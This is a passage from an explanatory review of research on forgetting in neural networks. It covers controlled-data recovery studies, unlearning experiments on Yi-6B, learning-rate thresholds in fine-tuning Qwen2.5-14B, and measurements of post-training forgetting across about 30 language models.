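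Progress on the new task is also a better guide than the number of steps to when the collapse reaches its lowest point. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, the lowest point moved between steps 34 and 100, but the transformer had always learned 36–44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, it had learned 89% by the lowest point.

### From controlled data to large models

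Controlled data let researchers say exactly what a network once knew, but the data also build in the conditions under study. Palit and colleagues chose answers that did not overlap, and they expect recovery to be weaker on real data. Luo and colleagues call their separation of timescales "a general phenomenon", but they found it only "in limited cases" when they trained two code-writing models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single formatting style.

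Machine unlearning provides evidence from a larger model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used 100 successive deletion requests to make Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn chosen texts. At a low learning rate, accuracy on those texts fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and brief retraining on them raised it to 80.0%. At a rate six times as high, accuracy fell to about zero, and retraining raised it only to 2.1%. The internal representations had also moved more than ten times as far at the higher rate, a sign of lasting loss that was not visible in the output scores.

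That procedure deliberately raises the loss on old texts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does not aim to. The high rate also ruined the model's accuracy on texts it was meant to keep, so recovery may have failed because the model was damaged generally rather than because particular knowledge was erased.

In ordinary fine-tuning, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also found that severe degradation begins above a threshold learning rate. Its main results held for the larger model Qwen2.5-14B, where suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. Most of the damage appeared in tests that required the model to write an answer, while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU were comparatively stable. This is consistent with the model losing access to knowledge it still has, because choosing a listed answer demands less than producing one, but the scores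 alone can't establish this.

Developers' own training methods seem to cause less forgetting than many laboratory training sequences. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. They counted questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and got wrong afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. Some losses were failures of access. For example, models specialised for code sometimes added unwanted code after an answer, and a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The counts compare only the start and end of each stage, so they can't distinguish facts that collapsed and stayed hidden from facts that slowly eroded.
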